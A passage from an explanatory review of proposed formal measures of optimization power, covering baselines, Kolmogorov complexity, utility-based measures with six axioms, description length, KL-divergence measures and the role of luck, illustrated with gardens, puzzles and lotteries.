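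To get the larger number, the visitor has to forget that the friend is a competent driver while remembering the streets, the car and the location of the airport. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would need an "agency detector", because we must separate the agent from its surroundings before we can selectively forget it. He concludes that the measure can check a claim that something is an agent, but can't find agents.

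A commenter replied that the deletion comes naturally and gives meaningful results. When he admires a friend's competence, he imagines what a typical person would have done and considers the difference. Sometimes no deletion is necessary. Someone who climbs a hill expecting forest and finds a grid of suburban houses had no optimizer in mind to forget, so their honest expectations provide the baseline. Demski agreed that the method works in many cases but doubted that anyone could make it mathematically satisfying without an agency detector. The commenter's alternative was to compare what happened with every way the system might have gone, though he acknowledged that this requires probabilities for all of those trajectories. (Flint's definition, discussed in "More outcomes, lucky outcomes and attainable outcomes", needs no baseline.)

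Altair's *Draft* on tools suggests how a detector might work. We change one part of a system at a time, rerun the system, and see whether it still reaches states high in the ordering. If it no longer does, the optimizer is probably in the part we changed. This could answer Demski's objection. A crude baseline, such as equal probabilities for all states, would be enough to show that the system optimizes and to find the part responsible. We could then remove that part to get a better baseline.

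But the test doesn't distinguish a driver from a car. Scrambling the friend's memory stops the car from reaching the airport, and so does scrambling the engine. The test can also go wrong if a change creates a new threat, which Altair compares to an asteroid that destroys the optimizer from outside. Some optimizers also have no particular location. Life would grow back over any square mile of the Earth we cleared, so no single region contains natural selection.

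Demski's own solution avoids deleting anything. He asks whether an observer who learned the agent's choice would adopt it. If *A* is the set of options, his condition is

$$C_1\big(A \mid C_2(A)=a\big)=a$$

where *C*<sub>2</sub>(*A*) is the agent's choice and *C*<sub>1</sub> is what the observer would choose, given the agent's goal and the news that the agent chose *a*. A visitor who wants to reach the airport would copy each of the friend's turns. The visitor therefore "endorses" the friend as an optimizer for that goal, and can do so while believing everything they actually believe about the friend.

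Endorsement is yes-or-no, but Demski hoped to rank agents by asking whose choice an observer would follow after learning both agents' choices. A commenter found a counterexample. Suppose three advisers help someone bet on a hidden coin. Ann has seen the coin and misreports it once in 100 times. Ben has also seen it but is wrong one time in four. Cal says "heads" whenever Ann is wrong and "tails" whenever she is right. Cal's word alone carries no information about the coin, so the bettor should follow Ben over Cal, and should follow Ann over Ben. But a bettor who hears only Ann and Cal shouldn't always follow Ann, because she is wrong whenever Cal says "heads", and the bettor should then bet against her. The comparisons therefore don't form a consistent ranking and can't measure strength without some further restriction on the advisers.

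Endorsement also depends on how capable the observer is. Another commenter pointed out that a strong chess player won't endorse a weaker player's moves, even if a beginner would. A critic thought children should still count as agents even though adults do everything better. Demski suggested judging such cases as an observer with less time, memory or information would. That works for the child, but someone must then decide how limited the observer should be, which is much like choosing a base level of intelligence.

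### Whether strength is in the world or in the observer

Several commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought the dependence on beliefs was a deeper fault. Altair answered that the surprise is relative to a world without an optimizer, but this didn't satisfy them. One of them argued that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything.

The critic also found surprise an odd basis for a definition, since nobody would define an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is here" predicts what we see, or expect to develop an atomic theory from such a definition. Altair replied that he defines optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering, and that the bits only measure how much of it there is, as length measures an object without defining what an object is. Another commenter answered that length seems to be a property of the object, while the bits seem to be a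 property of somebody's map of the world. Altair's distinction answers the objection to his definition of optimization, but it helps less in comparing the strength of optimizers, because strength is the amount, and the amount still depends on the probabilities someone assigns.

The tidying robot's score depends on beliefs about what would happen in the room without it. Another commenter pointed out that anyone uneasy about relying on an imagined room could run a controlled experiment. They would set up a messy room and record what happens with the robot, then set up the room the same way and record what happens without it.

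This is a good reply, and it makes the score testable when the score is small. If an empty room ends up tidy once in 2,048 trials, about 20,000 trials without the robot would produce around ten tidy rooms, enough to estimate the 11 bits to within about half a bit. (Nobody could run enough trials to see a pile of atoms become a Toyota Corolla.)

However, the experimenter must choose what "the same way again" means. If the experimenter reproduced every detail of the room, and the laws of physics left nothing to chance, every trial without the robot would end identically. The room would always be untidy, giving the robot an infinite score, or always tidy, giving it zero. The experimenter therefore has to let something vary, such as the day of the week or who visits the room, and that choice determines the probability of a tidy room. So knowing everything about the room without the robot does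 cause trouble, though knowing everything about the robot does not. Once we decide what may vary, the frequency of tidy rooms is a fact about the world that different observers can check.

A similar choice arises with tacos, which a commenter noted are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. If we count all possible worlds, getting a taco scores the same in both places. We can fix this by using local probabilities. If people who aren't looking for a taco end up with one on 1 day in 8 in Berkeley and 1 day in a million in the desert, the scores are 3 bits and about 20 bits. But the commenter objected that to choose these probabilities, we already have to know roughly how hard it is to get a taco, which is what we wanted to measure.

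The probabilities don't have to come from a prior judgment of difficulty, because we can count taco stands and watch what people eat without any theory of optimization. But we still have to choose which people to watch. A traveler carrying a cool box full of tacos will find them easy to get in the desert, and someone has to decide whether the box belongs to the baseline or to the traveler.

### Kolmogorov complexity as a neutral baseline

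The same commenter compared the problem to one in thermodynamics. If entropy is only our uncertainty about a system, we seem forced to say that ice melts because we become more uncertain about it. Altair answered with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates a given string. A short program can print a million zeros, but a typical record of a million coin tosses needs a program about as long as the record. He argued that an ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what anyone knows about them. He suspected that a system is objectively optimized when the complexity of its state falls, though he was still working through the mathematics.

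Complexity could also provide a baseline. If an outcome's shortest program has *K* bits, we can give the outcome a probability proportional to 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so that simpler outcomes are more likely. This is a slightly different form of the Solomonoff prior from the previous section, and at first sight it doesn't require anyone to choose probabilities.

But Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) starts from this dependence and from Kolmogorov's observation that some languages are optimal. No other language can give complexities that are lower than an optimal language's by more than a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can run in another if we add an interpreter. If two languages each have a 5,000-bit interpreter for the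 other, their complexities differ by at most 5,000 bits for every string. That difference hardly matters for a string of a billion bits. But the friend's drive to the airport scores at most 15.8 bits in our comparison with other drivers, and changing the language could make a much larger difference than that.

*K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* makes a different complaint, that Kolmogorov complexity counts only the shortest program for a job even when many programs can do it. Bubblesort, quicksort and mergesort, for example, all sort a list. The post prefers a cross-entropy that adds up the probabilities of all the programs that work. For strings, the two quantities differ by at most a constant, by a standard result called the coding theorem, so the change doesn't remove the dependence on programming language. Kolmogorov complexity is also hard to use in practice, because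 no algorithm can calculate it for every string.

More basically, Altair's suggestion that falling complexity *is* optimization leaves out preferences. It would count a vandal who overwrites a library's digital archive with zeros as optimizing, because the archive's complexity falls greatly, but not a composer who saves a song on a blank disk, because the disk's complexity rises. Measuring optimization by the fall in complexity can also give a very different score from using complexity as the baseline. Changing ten million random bits to zeros lowers their complexity by almost ten million bits, but the same zeros score only about 200 bits when complexity is the baseline, as they did under the Solomonoff prior.

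Physics limits the suggestion too. In a closed system with simple, reversible laws, we could in principle calculate the final state from the initial state, the laws and the time elapsed, or work backward from the final state to the initial one, so the complexity of the whole state hardly changes. An optimizer can make one part simpler only by making another part more complicated, much as Yudkowsky's switch gives off a photon of waste heat, and we again need a preference ordering to decide which part matters. The commenter who listed the broken physical laws had warned that people who try to do without a chosen baseline end up with one anyway and pretend that it is objective.

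## Measures that count how much better an outcome is

Even when people agree on the baseline, Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes. In the gardener example, let the five crops have utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Compared with the neglected plot, a prize crop scores 4 bits, a good crop 3, a poor crop 1 and no crop 0. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores a plan by averaging the bits for its possible outcomes. Early planting, with its 60% chance of the prize, averages 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 bits. Late planting averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3, which is also 2.4. The two plans tie, though early planting has an expected utility of 3.0 and late planting 2.4. They would still tie if the prize were worth a hundred times as much, because the order of the crops would be the same.

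### Gambles

Armstrong looked for a rule that would extend the measure from definite outcomes to gambles, and found that the obvious ones fail. Suppose eight equally likely outcomes have utilities from 0 to 7, and an agent has an even chance of getting the best (3 bits) or the fourth best (1 bit). If bits behaved like entropy, we would average the two scores and add 1 bit for the uncertainty between them. That gives the gamble 3 bits, the same as a guaranteed best outcome, even though the gamble is worse.

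Without the extra bit, the gamble scores 2 bits, the same as a guaranteed second-best outcome. If the utility of the best outcome rises from 7 to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far more valuable than the second-best outcome. If the utility of the second-best outcome then rises to ten trillion minus one, that outcome becomes worth almost twice as much as the gamble. Both still score 2 bits because the order of the outcomes never changes.

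Armstrong also tried counting every possible gamble as an outcome, with all gambles equally likely. A guaranteed best outcome then scores infinitely many bits, because a randomly chosen gamble has no chance of being as good. If we keep the averaging rule as well, a gamble with one chance in 10<sup>1000</sup> of the best outcome and the worst outcome otherwise also scores infinitely many bits, even though nearly every other gamble is better.

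A sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, published by the same writers in August 2023, gives a smaller example of what goes wrong. Three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, and a baseline probability of 1/3 each. One plan guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the worst or the best.

| Plan | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed middle outcome | 3 | 0.58 |
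| Do nothing (the baseline) | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Even chance of worst or best | 2 | 0.79 |

The averages put the three plans in exactly the wrong order. The gamble is worse than doing nothing and gets the highest score.

This happens because averaging the bits treats them as a utility function. In bits, the three outcomes are worth 0, 0.58 and 1.58, so the step from middle to best counts for more than the step from worst to middle. In the agent's own utilities, the step from middle to best is worth only 1, while the step from worst to middle is worth 3. An ordering of outcomes doesn't determine an attitude to risk, but averaging the bits introduces one, based on baseline probabilities that have nothing to do with what the agent wants.

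One reply to Armstrong was to drop the averaging rule and ask what fraction of all gambles have at least as high an expected utility. In the three-outcome case, a quarter of all gambles do at least as well as the guaranteed 3, and two thirds do at least as well as the even chance. The better plan therefore scores higher, with 2 bits against 0.58. But this method needs utilities to rank the gambles, and treating all gambles as equally likely is a strange baseline. Armstrong objected that a gamble only expresses uncertainty about which definite outcome will occur, so it shouldn't be counted as another outcome alongside the definite ones.

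### Choosing a reference point

Altair had already tried to build a measure from expected utility. In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, he imagined two optimizers that reach the same utility and have the same baseline chance of doing better. The better outcomes available to the second are much better than those available to the first. The second seems less impressive because it missed so much more, but both get the same score in bits.

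He wanted a measure with the same sign as the change in expected utility. He also wanted constant optimization power to make expected utility grow exponentially, because optimizers tend to improve their own ability to optimize. The rate of change of expected utility, *EU′*, meets the first condition but not the second. *EU′/EU* meets the second, but it has the wrong sign when expected utility is negative and falling, since a negative number divided by a negative number is positive. That left

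$$\mathrm{OP}=\frac{EU'}{|EU|}$$

("Whether speed alone makes a stronger optimizer" covers the use of rates.) Altair found the absolute value ad hoc and disliked the infinite score at *EU* = 0. The infinite score is a serious flaw because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Early planting raises the gardener's expected utility from 1.0 to 3.0, which gives a score of 2 if we replace the rate with the total change. Adding 10 to every utility lowers the score to 0.18, while subtracting 1 from every utility makes it infinite.

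Altair suggested that utility has a natural zero, at having no resources, which would give any existing optimizer positive expected utility. A commenter replied that this confuses the value of the present state of the world with the means of improving future ones. Another reader, in *What is optimization power, formally?*, called the attempt promising but inconclusive.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead measures every utility from the worst possible outcome. Altair's problem disappears, because adding a constant to all the utilities raises the worst one too. If *w* is the worst outcome, the score of an outcome *x* is

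$$-\log_2\frac{\sum_{u(y)\ge u(x)}p(y)\,[u(y)-u(w)]}{\sum_{y}p(y)\,[u(y)-u(w)]}$$

The fraction is the share of the baseline's expected utility, measured above the minimum, that comes from outcomes at least as good as *x*. For the neglected plot, the prize crop supplies 5/16 of this expected utility, so reaching it scores 1.68 bits.

Now add a sixth outcome, in which a meteorite destroys the village, with utility −1,000 and probability zero. The gardener's situation is unchanged, but the score of the prize crop rises to 3.99 bits. All the ordinary crops are now about equally far above the worst outcome, so the fraction is close to their plain probability, and the formula gives almost the same answer as Yudkowsky's. (Both the review and its sequel claim that such an outcome can make the score as low as we like. That would be true of a simpler measure, the logarithm of the ratio of expected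 utility above the minimum after planting to that before planting. Adding the meteorite lowers this measure from 1.58 bits to 0.003 for early planting.) Both measures can therefore depend heavily on an outcome that will never happen. The formula also fails the three-outcome test, because it gives 0 bits to the guaranteed 3 and 0.40 to the gamble.

One commenter suggested measuring utility from the status quo instead of from the worst outcome. The formula would then divide by zero, because its denominator is the baseline's expected utility minus the reference point, and the two would be equal.

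Commenters on both posts suggested a simpler measure, the gain in expected utility divided by a standard deviation. If we use the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which is 1.37 for the neglected plot, early planting scores 2.0/1.37 = 1.46 and late planting scores 1.02. These scores are the same whichever zero and unit we choose for utility. The meteorite doesn't affect them as long as its probability is zero. But if it has a one-in-a-million chance of striking the neglected plot and its utility is −10,000, the standard deviation rises to about 10 and the score for early planting falls to 0.2, even if the plan averts the meteorite.

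Another suggestion was to divide the gain by the largest gain possible, so that a perfect result scores 1. Early planting gains 2 out of a possible 4, so it scores 0.5. The commenter recommended this measure for strong optimizers and standard deviations for weak ones. Adding a terrible outcome with probability zero doesn't change the score, but adding a wonderful one does. If we add an unreachable outcome with a utility of 1,000, early planting scores 0.002.

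### Utility as description length

A more elegant approach connects utility to data compression. An efficient code gives short codewords to likely messages and long ones to unlikely ones. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". The best codeword for a message of probability *P* has −log<sub>2</sub> *P* bits. A code designed for the wrong probabilities makes messages longer on average than necessary.

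Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, uses a code that is wrong on purpose. Its probabilities describe the world as the optimizer wants it to be. Someone who wants a house uses a code in which worlds with a house have short descriptions and worlds with a pile of lumber have long ones. Building the house shortens the description of the world. To turn any utility function into such a code, give each outcome the probability

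$$m(x)=\frac{2^{\alpha u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{\alpha u(y)}}$$

where α is any positive number. The codeword for *x* then has −α*u*(*x*) bits plus a constant, so maximizing expected utility and minimizing average description length are the same task.

In the garden, with α = 1, the five crops have weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and 32, which add up to 47. Dividing each weight by 47 gives its crop's probability, and the corresponding codeword lengths are 5.55 bits for no crop, 4.55 for a poor one, 3.55 for a fair one, 2.55 for a good one and 0.55 for the prize. Practical codes can approach such fractional lengths by encoding many messages together. Encoding the crop takes 4.55 bits on average for the neglected plot, 3.15 for late planting and 2.55 for early planting. Compared with neglect, early planting saves 2 bits and late planting saves 1.4, exactly their gains in expected utility.

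That exact match is also the weakness, because the measure depends on the unit of utility, which is as arbitrary as before. If we multiply the utilities by 10, early planting saves 20 bits. The choice of zero no longer matters, since adding a constant to the utilities doesn't change the result. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the extra "bits" are just renamed units of utility. One commenter thought that real systems might supply the missing scale if they choose better options more often but not always. How sharply their choices respond to utility would then determine α, much as the parameter *k* does in the railway junction model. It isn't clear how to find α in a real system.

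Wentworth valued the equivalence for a different reason, which is that the average description length is the sum of the entropy of *q*, the distribution the optimizer brings about, and the KL divergence of *q* from *m*. An optimizer reduces the entropy by making the world more predictable, and reduces the divergence by making the world resemble the target. For early planting, the entropy is 0.97 bits and the divergence is 1.58 bits. When the entropy can't change, the optimizer can only shorten the description by making the world resemble the target. A commenter pointed out that the neuroscientist Karl Friston uses the same construction in his theory of the brain, often turning a utility function into a preferred distribution with this formula.

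Another commenter, localdeity, disputed whether compression is a good measure of how much someone has optimized. In localdeity's example, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible states of the world, and an agent hates a randomly chosen quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Identifying one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, so avoiding the hated states shortens the description by only 0.42 bits, however terrible those states are.

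Wentworth considered this a strength because such an agent is easy to satisfy and requires little sacrifice from other agents. He contrasted this with changes in utility, which can be called "large" only relative to other changes in the same utility function. But the 0.42 bits come from counting liked states, not from the formula. If liked states have utility 1 and hated ones 0, moving from a random state to a liked one shortens the average codeword by α/4 bits, which is 0.25 bits if α is 1 and 25 bits if α is 100. So the formula doesn't provide the absolute scale that his reply relies on.

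The exchange then turned to effort. Ten heavy rocks must go into a wall of 100 cubbyholes, in ten rows of ten. One person wants them in the bottom row and another in the top row. Both preferences pick out one arrangement, so they narrow the possibilities equally, but filling the top row takes more work. Wentworth answered that energy matters because the agent could use it elsewhere, so a complete account would include the other things whose descriptions that energy could have shortened. The critic replied with an example in which two people use the same amount of energy, one to turn a single huge die and the other to arrange a thousand small ones. The second person narrows the possibilities far more, so compression and effort remain different quantities even when the account includes energy.

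### Six requirements and what they leave

After these attempts, the 2023 sequel listed the properties that a utility-based measure ought to have. Let *p* be the baseline distribution, *q* the distribution the agent brings about and *u* its utility function. The score OP(*p*, *q*, *u*) should meet six requirements:

1. **Continuity.** Small changes in the probabilities or utilities don't make the score jump.
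2. **Scale invariance.** Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. **Translation invariance.** Adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
4. **Zero for no gain.** If *q* has the same expected utility as *p*, the score is zero.
5. **Strict monotonicity.** If one plan has a higher expected utility than another, it has a higher score.
6. **Convex-linearity.** If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two plans, its score is the average of theirs, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

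(The utility function has to distinguish at least two outcomes. Otherwise the first two requirements conflict with the fifth, because we could shrink every difference in utility toward zero without changing the score, and continuity would make that score equal to the one for complete indifference.)

The sixth requirement comes from the analogy with information theory, in which the entropy of a distribution is the average information in its outcomes. An informal seventh requirement was that the measure should be interesting and not weird. "Interesting" means it should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly. "Not weird" excludes measures that depend on an imaginary meteorite.

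The first six requirements turn out to allow only

$$\mathrm{OP}(p,q,u)=a\,\big(E_q[u]-E_p[u]\big)$$

where *E*<sub>*q*</sub>[*u*] is the expected utility under *q*, and *a* is a positive factor that may depend on *p* and *u* but not on *q*. The score is the gain in expected utility, in some choice of units.

The proof starts from the fact that any distribution is a mixture of certainties. Early planting, for example, is a mixture of 40% "certainly no crop" and 60% "certainly the prize". By convex-linearity, a plan's score is the average of some number *v*(*x*) over its outcomes. By strict monotonicity, averages of *v* rank all gambles in the same order as averages of *u*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that two utility functions which rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and zero, so *v* = *au* + *b* for some positive *a*. Doing nothing must score zero, so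 *b* = −*aE*<sub>*p*</sub>[*u*], which gives the formula. The two invariance requirements mean that *a* must shrink when the utilities are scaled up, and continuity means that *a* can't change abruptly.

The standard-deviation measure fits this pattern, with *a* equal to one divided by the baseline's standard deviation, provided that the baseline has some spread. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst outcomes also fits. For a given baseline and utility function, all such measures give the same ratio between any two plans' strengths. Early planting's gain is 2.0 and late planting's is 1.4, so early planting is 1.43 times as strong as late planting. The choice of *a* matters only when we compare agents that have different goals or face different baselines, and the six requirements don't determine it. One commenter concluded that a utility-based measure should be used to compare only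 agents with the same utility function.

The sequel treats the result as moderately strong evidence that no good measure exists, but allows that a cleverly chosen factor might still be interesting. A natural extra requirement is that scores should add across independent problems, as information does, and the sequel recommends further work on this. The standard-deviation measure fails this requirement. If the gardener plants 100 independent plots early and cares about the total, the gain is 100 times as large but the standard deviation is only 10 times as large, so the score is 14.6, while the plots' separate scores add up to 146.

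The proposals so far violate the requirements in different places:

| Measure | 1. Continuous | 2. Scale | 3. Translation | 4. Zero for no gain | 5. Monotonic | 6. Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits, averaged | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Utility above the worst outcome | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Altair's, as a total change | except at zero | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
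| Description length saved | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gain in standard deviations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A commenter on the sequel questioned the fourth and fifth requirements. Suppose someone wants to maximize income and could take a menial job or commit an armed robbery and get away with it. If the job pays more, these requirements give it the higher score, even though the robbery is harder to pull off. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization, and that someone who robs a bank without enjoying it or profiting much isn't very impressive. They disagree about what "optimization" should mean, and someone who wants to measure difficulty has reason to reject strict monotonicity.

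### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, proposed a measure that gives up convex-linearity. It starts from a measure of disturbance, meaning how far an action changes the probabilities, whether for better or worse. An agent's score is the *smallest* disturbance that would achieve at least as high an expected utility. With KL divergence as the disturbance, the formula is

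$$\mathrm{OP}(p,q,u)=\min_{p'\,:\,E_{p'}[u]\,\ge\,E_q[u]}D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$$

An agent therefore gets no credit for changes that didn't help. If it could have done equally well by shifting the odds slightly, the rest of what it did was unnecessary.

In the three-outcome case, a guaranteed 3 is a drastic change from the baseline because it removes two outcomes entirely. But a much smaller change, to probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for the worst, middle and best outcomes, also gives an expected utility of 3. No smaller change does so. The guaranteed 3 therefore scores the size of that change, 0.14 bits.

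The formula gives zero to any plan that lowers expected utility, so the sequel adds a negative counterpart, the least disturbance that would restore the original expected utility. The gamble between 0 and 4 scores −0.02 bits, below the guaranteed 3 and below doing nothing, as it should be. (This treats the loss as accidental damage. For a deliberate saboteur, the sequel suggests measuring the least disturbance that would do at least as much harm.)

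With only two outcomes, success and failure, the search for a smaller disturbance is unnecessary. An agent that raises the chance of success from *b* to *s* scores

$$b\log_2\frac{b}{s}+(1-b)\log_2\frac{1-b}{1-s}$$

The order of the two distributions matters a great deal here. The sequel puts the baseline first. If success has a baseline probability of 1/2, the scores in bits for the two possible orders are:

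| Chance of success achieved | Baseline first | Baseline second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 | 3.98 | 0.99 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 |

When the baseline comes first, an optimizer that is certain to get the best outcome has an infinite score unless the baseline was certain to get it too. A driver who is certain to catch the flight scores infinitely many bits against a taxi that would catch it 99 times in 100, while Yudkowsky's measure gives 0.01 bits. The score drops from infinity to zero when the taxi's chance reaches 1, so the sequel's claim that the measure is continuous is false in this case. The claim holds if every outcome always has a nonzero probability.

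With the baseline second, an agent that makes success certain scores 1 bit, which agrees with Yudkowsky's measure. Infinite scores now occur in different cases. An agent scores infinity if it gives any chance to a success that the baseline rules out, and minus infinity if it makes failure certain.

The two orders differ even more over many tasks. Suppose an agent faces 100 independent tasks, raises the chance of success on each from 1/2 to 0.9, and cares about the total number of successes. With the baseline second, the scores add, and the agent gets 53 bits. With the baseline first, it gets at most 2.32 bits, however many tasks there are, because a much cruder change would produce the same expected total. In that change, all the tasks succeed together with probability 0.8, and otherwise everything goes as it would have without the agent. If scores should add across independent tasks, which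 is a goal of the sequel, putting the baseline second is clearly better.

Neither order is convex-linear. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide between doing nothing, which leaves the chance of success at 0.5, and raising it to 0.9. The overall chance is 0.7. With the baseline first, that scores 0.13 bits, while the average of the two plans' scores is 0.37. We therefore can't calculate a plan's score from scores for single outcomes. In the analogy with information theory, the measure resembles entropy without a matching notion of information. Giving up convex-linearity seems acceptable, because that requirement is what reduced every other candidate to expected utility.

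### Whether optimization needs utilities at all

Altair used expected utility in his own 2012 attempt, but later came to think that the search for a utility-based measure confuses optimization with agency. On his definition, a system optimizes if its state moves up an ordering. In his view, only agents need utilities, which they use to choose between gambles such as early and late planting. Neither natural selection nor gradient descent makes such choices. Natural selection produces random mutations, some of which die out. Gradient descent, the method that trains most AI models, repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction reduces an error score. Altair wrote that he had never needed to put weights on the ordering when trying to understand optimization.

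One commenter replied that a mindless process can have weights too. If a ball rolling down a hill ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies might serve as something like a utility function. The commenter saw that this could become circular, because the ball's typical behavior would define its goal, and its behavior would then be measured against that goal. Altair answered that he was working only with deterministic systems, in which a ball follows a single path and "how often" has no meaning.

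When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking of states can still settle some comparisons between agents. Suppose one agent has an even chance of reaching the best or third-best state, and another has an even chance of reaching the second-best or fourth-best. The first agent does better whatever the utilities, because the best state beats the second-best and the third-best beats the fourth-best. But if the second agent instead reaches the second-best state nine times in ten and the fourth-best otherwise, it is more likely than the first to reach at least the second-best state, though only the first has any chance of reaching the best. Which agent is stronger then depends on how much better the best state is. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues that most interesting environments are uncertain in practice, so comparing agents will usually require utilities and not just ranks.

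One option discussed in that criticism is to use Altair's own bits as the values and add them up over time. But this turns ordinal optimization into maximizing a numerical reward, which was supposed to be unnecessary. Another reason for doubt is that, in the three-outcome case, an agent that maximized its expected bits would reject the guaranteed 3 and take the gamble.

Even without chance, ranks are hard to compare when the state of the world changes over time. If one agent keeps the world in its third-best state for a year, and another alternates between the best and the tenth best, averaging their ranks assumes that the steps between ranks are equal. We could judge each agent by its best state, which favors reaching a high rank once, or by its worst, which favors avoiding low ranks throughout. We could require every state to be at least as good as the one before, but that excludes an agent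 that accepts a small setback for a large gain later. We could also compare only the states on some final date, but which agent does better may depend on the date we choose.

Altair responded that he never adds up values along the way, because the earlier states no longer matter once we know how good the later state is. If an agent cares about having seen something in the past, its memory is part of the final state, so the ordering can depend on it. This works for a whole system but less well when we rank only the agent's environment, because that leaves out the agent's memory.

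The two sides disagree less than they seem to about comparing strength. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page that Altair wrote for Dovetail's wiki, defines optimization using two orderings, one of states and one of times. These are enough to tell whether a system is moving up the ordering of states over time. Altair concedes that we would typically need more structure, such as a probability measure or even a utility function, to say that one system is optimizing more strongly than another.

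## More outcomes, lucky outcomes and attainable outcomes

The claim that a more powerful optimizer achieves more in the real world can mean three things, although it sounds like a truism. The optimizer might bring about more outcomes, bring about outcomes that are harder to reach, or be able to reach a wider range of outcomes, whether or not it ever reaches them.

### Solving the same puzzle twice

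Suppose a puzzle has eight equally likely states, of which one is best, one is second best and the other six tie for last. A machine that always leaves the puzzle in its best state scores 3 bits. If someone scrambles the puzzle and the machine solves it again, there are 64 possible pairs of results. No other pair is as good as the one the machine produced, so its total rises to 6 bits. One commenter who worked through this example found it odd that running the machine twice should make it more powerful.

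Dividing the total by the number of runs brings the score back to 3 bits. But an average over a few runs can be misleading if the machine's results vary. Suppose another machine reaches the second-best state (2 bits) in two runs and the best state (3 bits) in a third, for a total of 7 bits and an average of 2.33. If it reaches the best state in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and the second-best in the other, its long-run average is 2.9999, and those three runs were unlucky.

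The commenter therefore proposed using the expected score per run. If *q*(*x*) is the probability that the optimizer produces outcome *x*, and OP(*x*) is Yudkowsky's score for that outcome, the expected score is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\mathrm{OP}(x)$$

A machine that reaches the best state with probability *s*, and the second best otherwise, has an expected score of 2 + *s* bits. We have to estimate *s* from the machine's record. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After one success in three runs, it gives an estimate of 2/5 for *s*, so the estimated score is 2.4 bits. Further runs make the estimate more accurate, but they don't by themselves raise the score.

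This repair changes the ranking of the two imaginary puzzle-solvers from the introduction. The quick agent won when we added up bits, but it scores only 2 bits per puzzle, while the slow agent scores 200. However, the ranking depends on what we choose to count as a run. If the quick agent gets its puzzles in batches of a thousand and each batch counts as one run, it scores 2,000 bits per run and wins again. The expected score therefore compares optimizers fairly only when they face the same task. It also averages bits over uncertain outcomes, the method that ranked a bad gamble above a better certainty in "Measures that count how much better an outcome is".

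Adding the scores is still right for measuring how much an optimizer has accomplished in one world, as with a gardener who tends two plots. ("Optimization power as the smallness of the target hit" covers when such totals are valid.) The commenter saw nothing strange in adding up a person's chess games, since each game is a part of the world that the person is trying to steer. But he didn't think his brain would become 100 times as powerful if someone uploaded it to a computer and ran it through the same universe 100 times. To describe the optimizer itself, we use its expected score instead of the total.

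The number of outcomes can also matter because the goal makes it matter. If two agents both want to solve as many puzzles as possible, and one solves a thousand while the other solves ten, the first has reached a better outcome by their shared ordering. We can then compare the two results directly, without adding up scores for separate puzzles. (A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's post, preferred bits per second to a fixed number of bits, a proposal that belongs to "Whether speed alone makes a stronger optimizer".)

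### The lottery winner

If strength means reaching outcomes that are hard to reach, a lucky optimizer can look strong. Suppose a lottery sells 2<sup>24</sup> tickets, or about 16.8 million, and one wins. The winner scores 24 bits when measured against a randomly chosen ticket, as much as the puzzle machine gets for eight perfect solutions.

A commenter objected to scoring actual outcomes because buying a ticket loses money on average, even if this ticket won. Armstrong replied that he had been discussing a choice among definite outcomes, and that anyone who could choose to win the lottery would do so. A real buyer chooses a gamble, and its expected score is 24 × 2<sup>−24</sup>, or about 0.0000014 bits, whichever ticket they buy.

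Luck is most misleading when we choose whom to measure after seeing the results. A process that doesn't optimize has at most a 1 in 2<sup>*b*</sup> chance of scoring *b* bits or more, so an agent we picked in advance will rarely reach 20 bits by luck. But among a million agents that all choose at random, the luckiest will typically score about 20 bits. We should therefore expect the most successful of a million investors to score about 20 bits even if none of them has any skill.

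How much an agent can do about luck also depends on the domain. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that intelligence can't influence fair roulette, helps slightly in blackjack, and matters a great deal in chess and Go. Everyone who bets on a single number at the same fair roulette wheel has the same expected score, so we can't use roulette to tell which player is the better optimizer.

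The commenter who proposed the expected score applied the idea to a whole human life. A person might happen to exert a trillion bits of optimization on the world, but average only a million across reruns of history from their birth with a few seemingly irrelevant details changed. Nobody can rerun history, so the average has to come from a model of what would have happened. As with the tidying robot, someone must also decide which details may vary.

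The critic of the lottery example suggested two other ways to discount luck. We could average an agent's results over a range of starting conditions, or take the worst of them. Taking the worst result gives no credit for lottery tickets, since nearly all of them lose. But a single hopeless starting condition, such as a fire in the computer room, then reduces any agent's score to zero.

### Easy goals and unreachable ones

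Averaging reduces the effect of luck, but the score still depends heavily on what the agent wants. No agent can score higher than its best outcome does. For the AI that vaporizes a coin to stop it landing heads, that maximum is only 1 bit, the same score a child gets by snatching the coin out of the air and laying it tails up.

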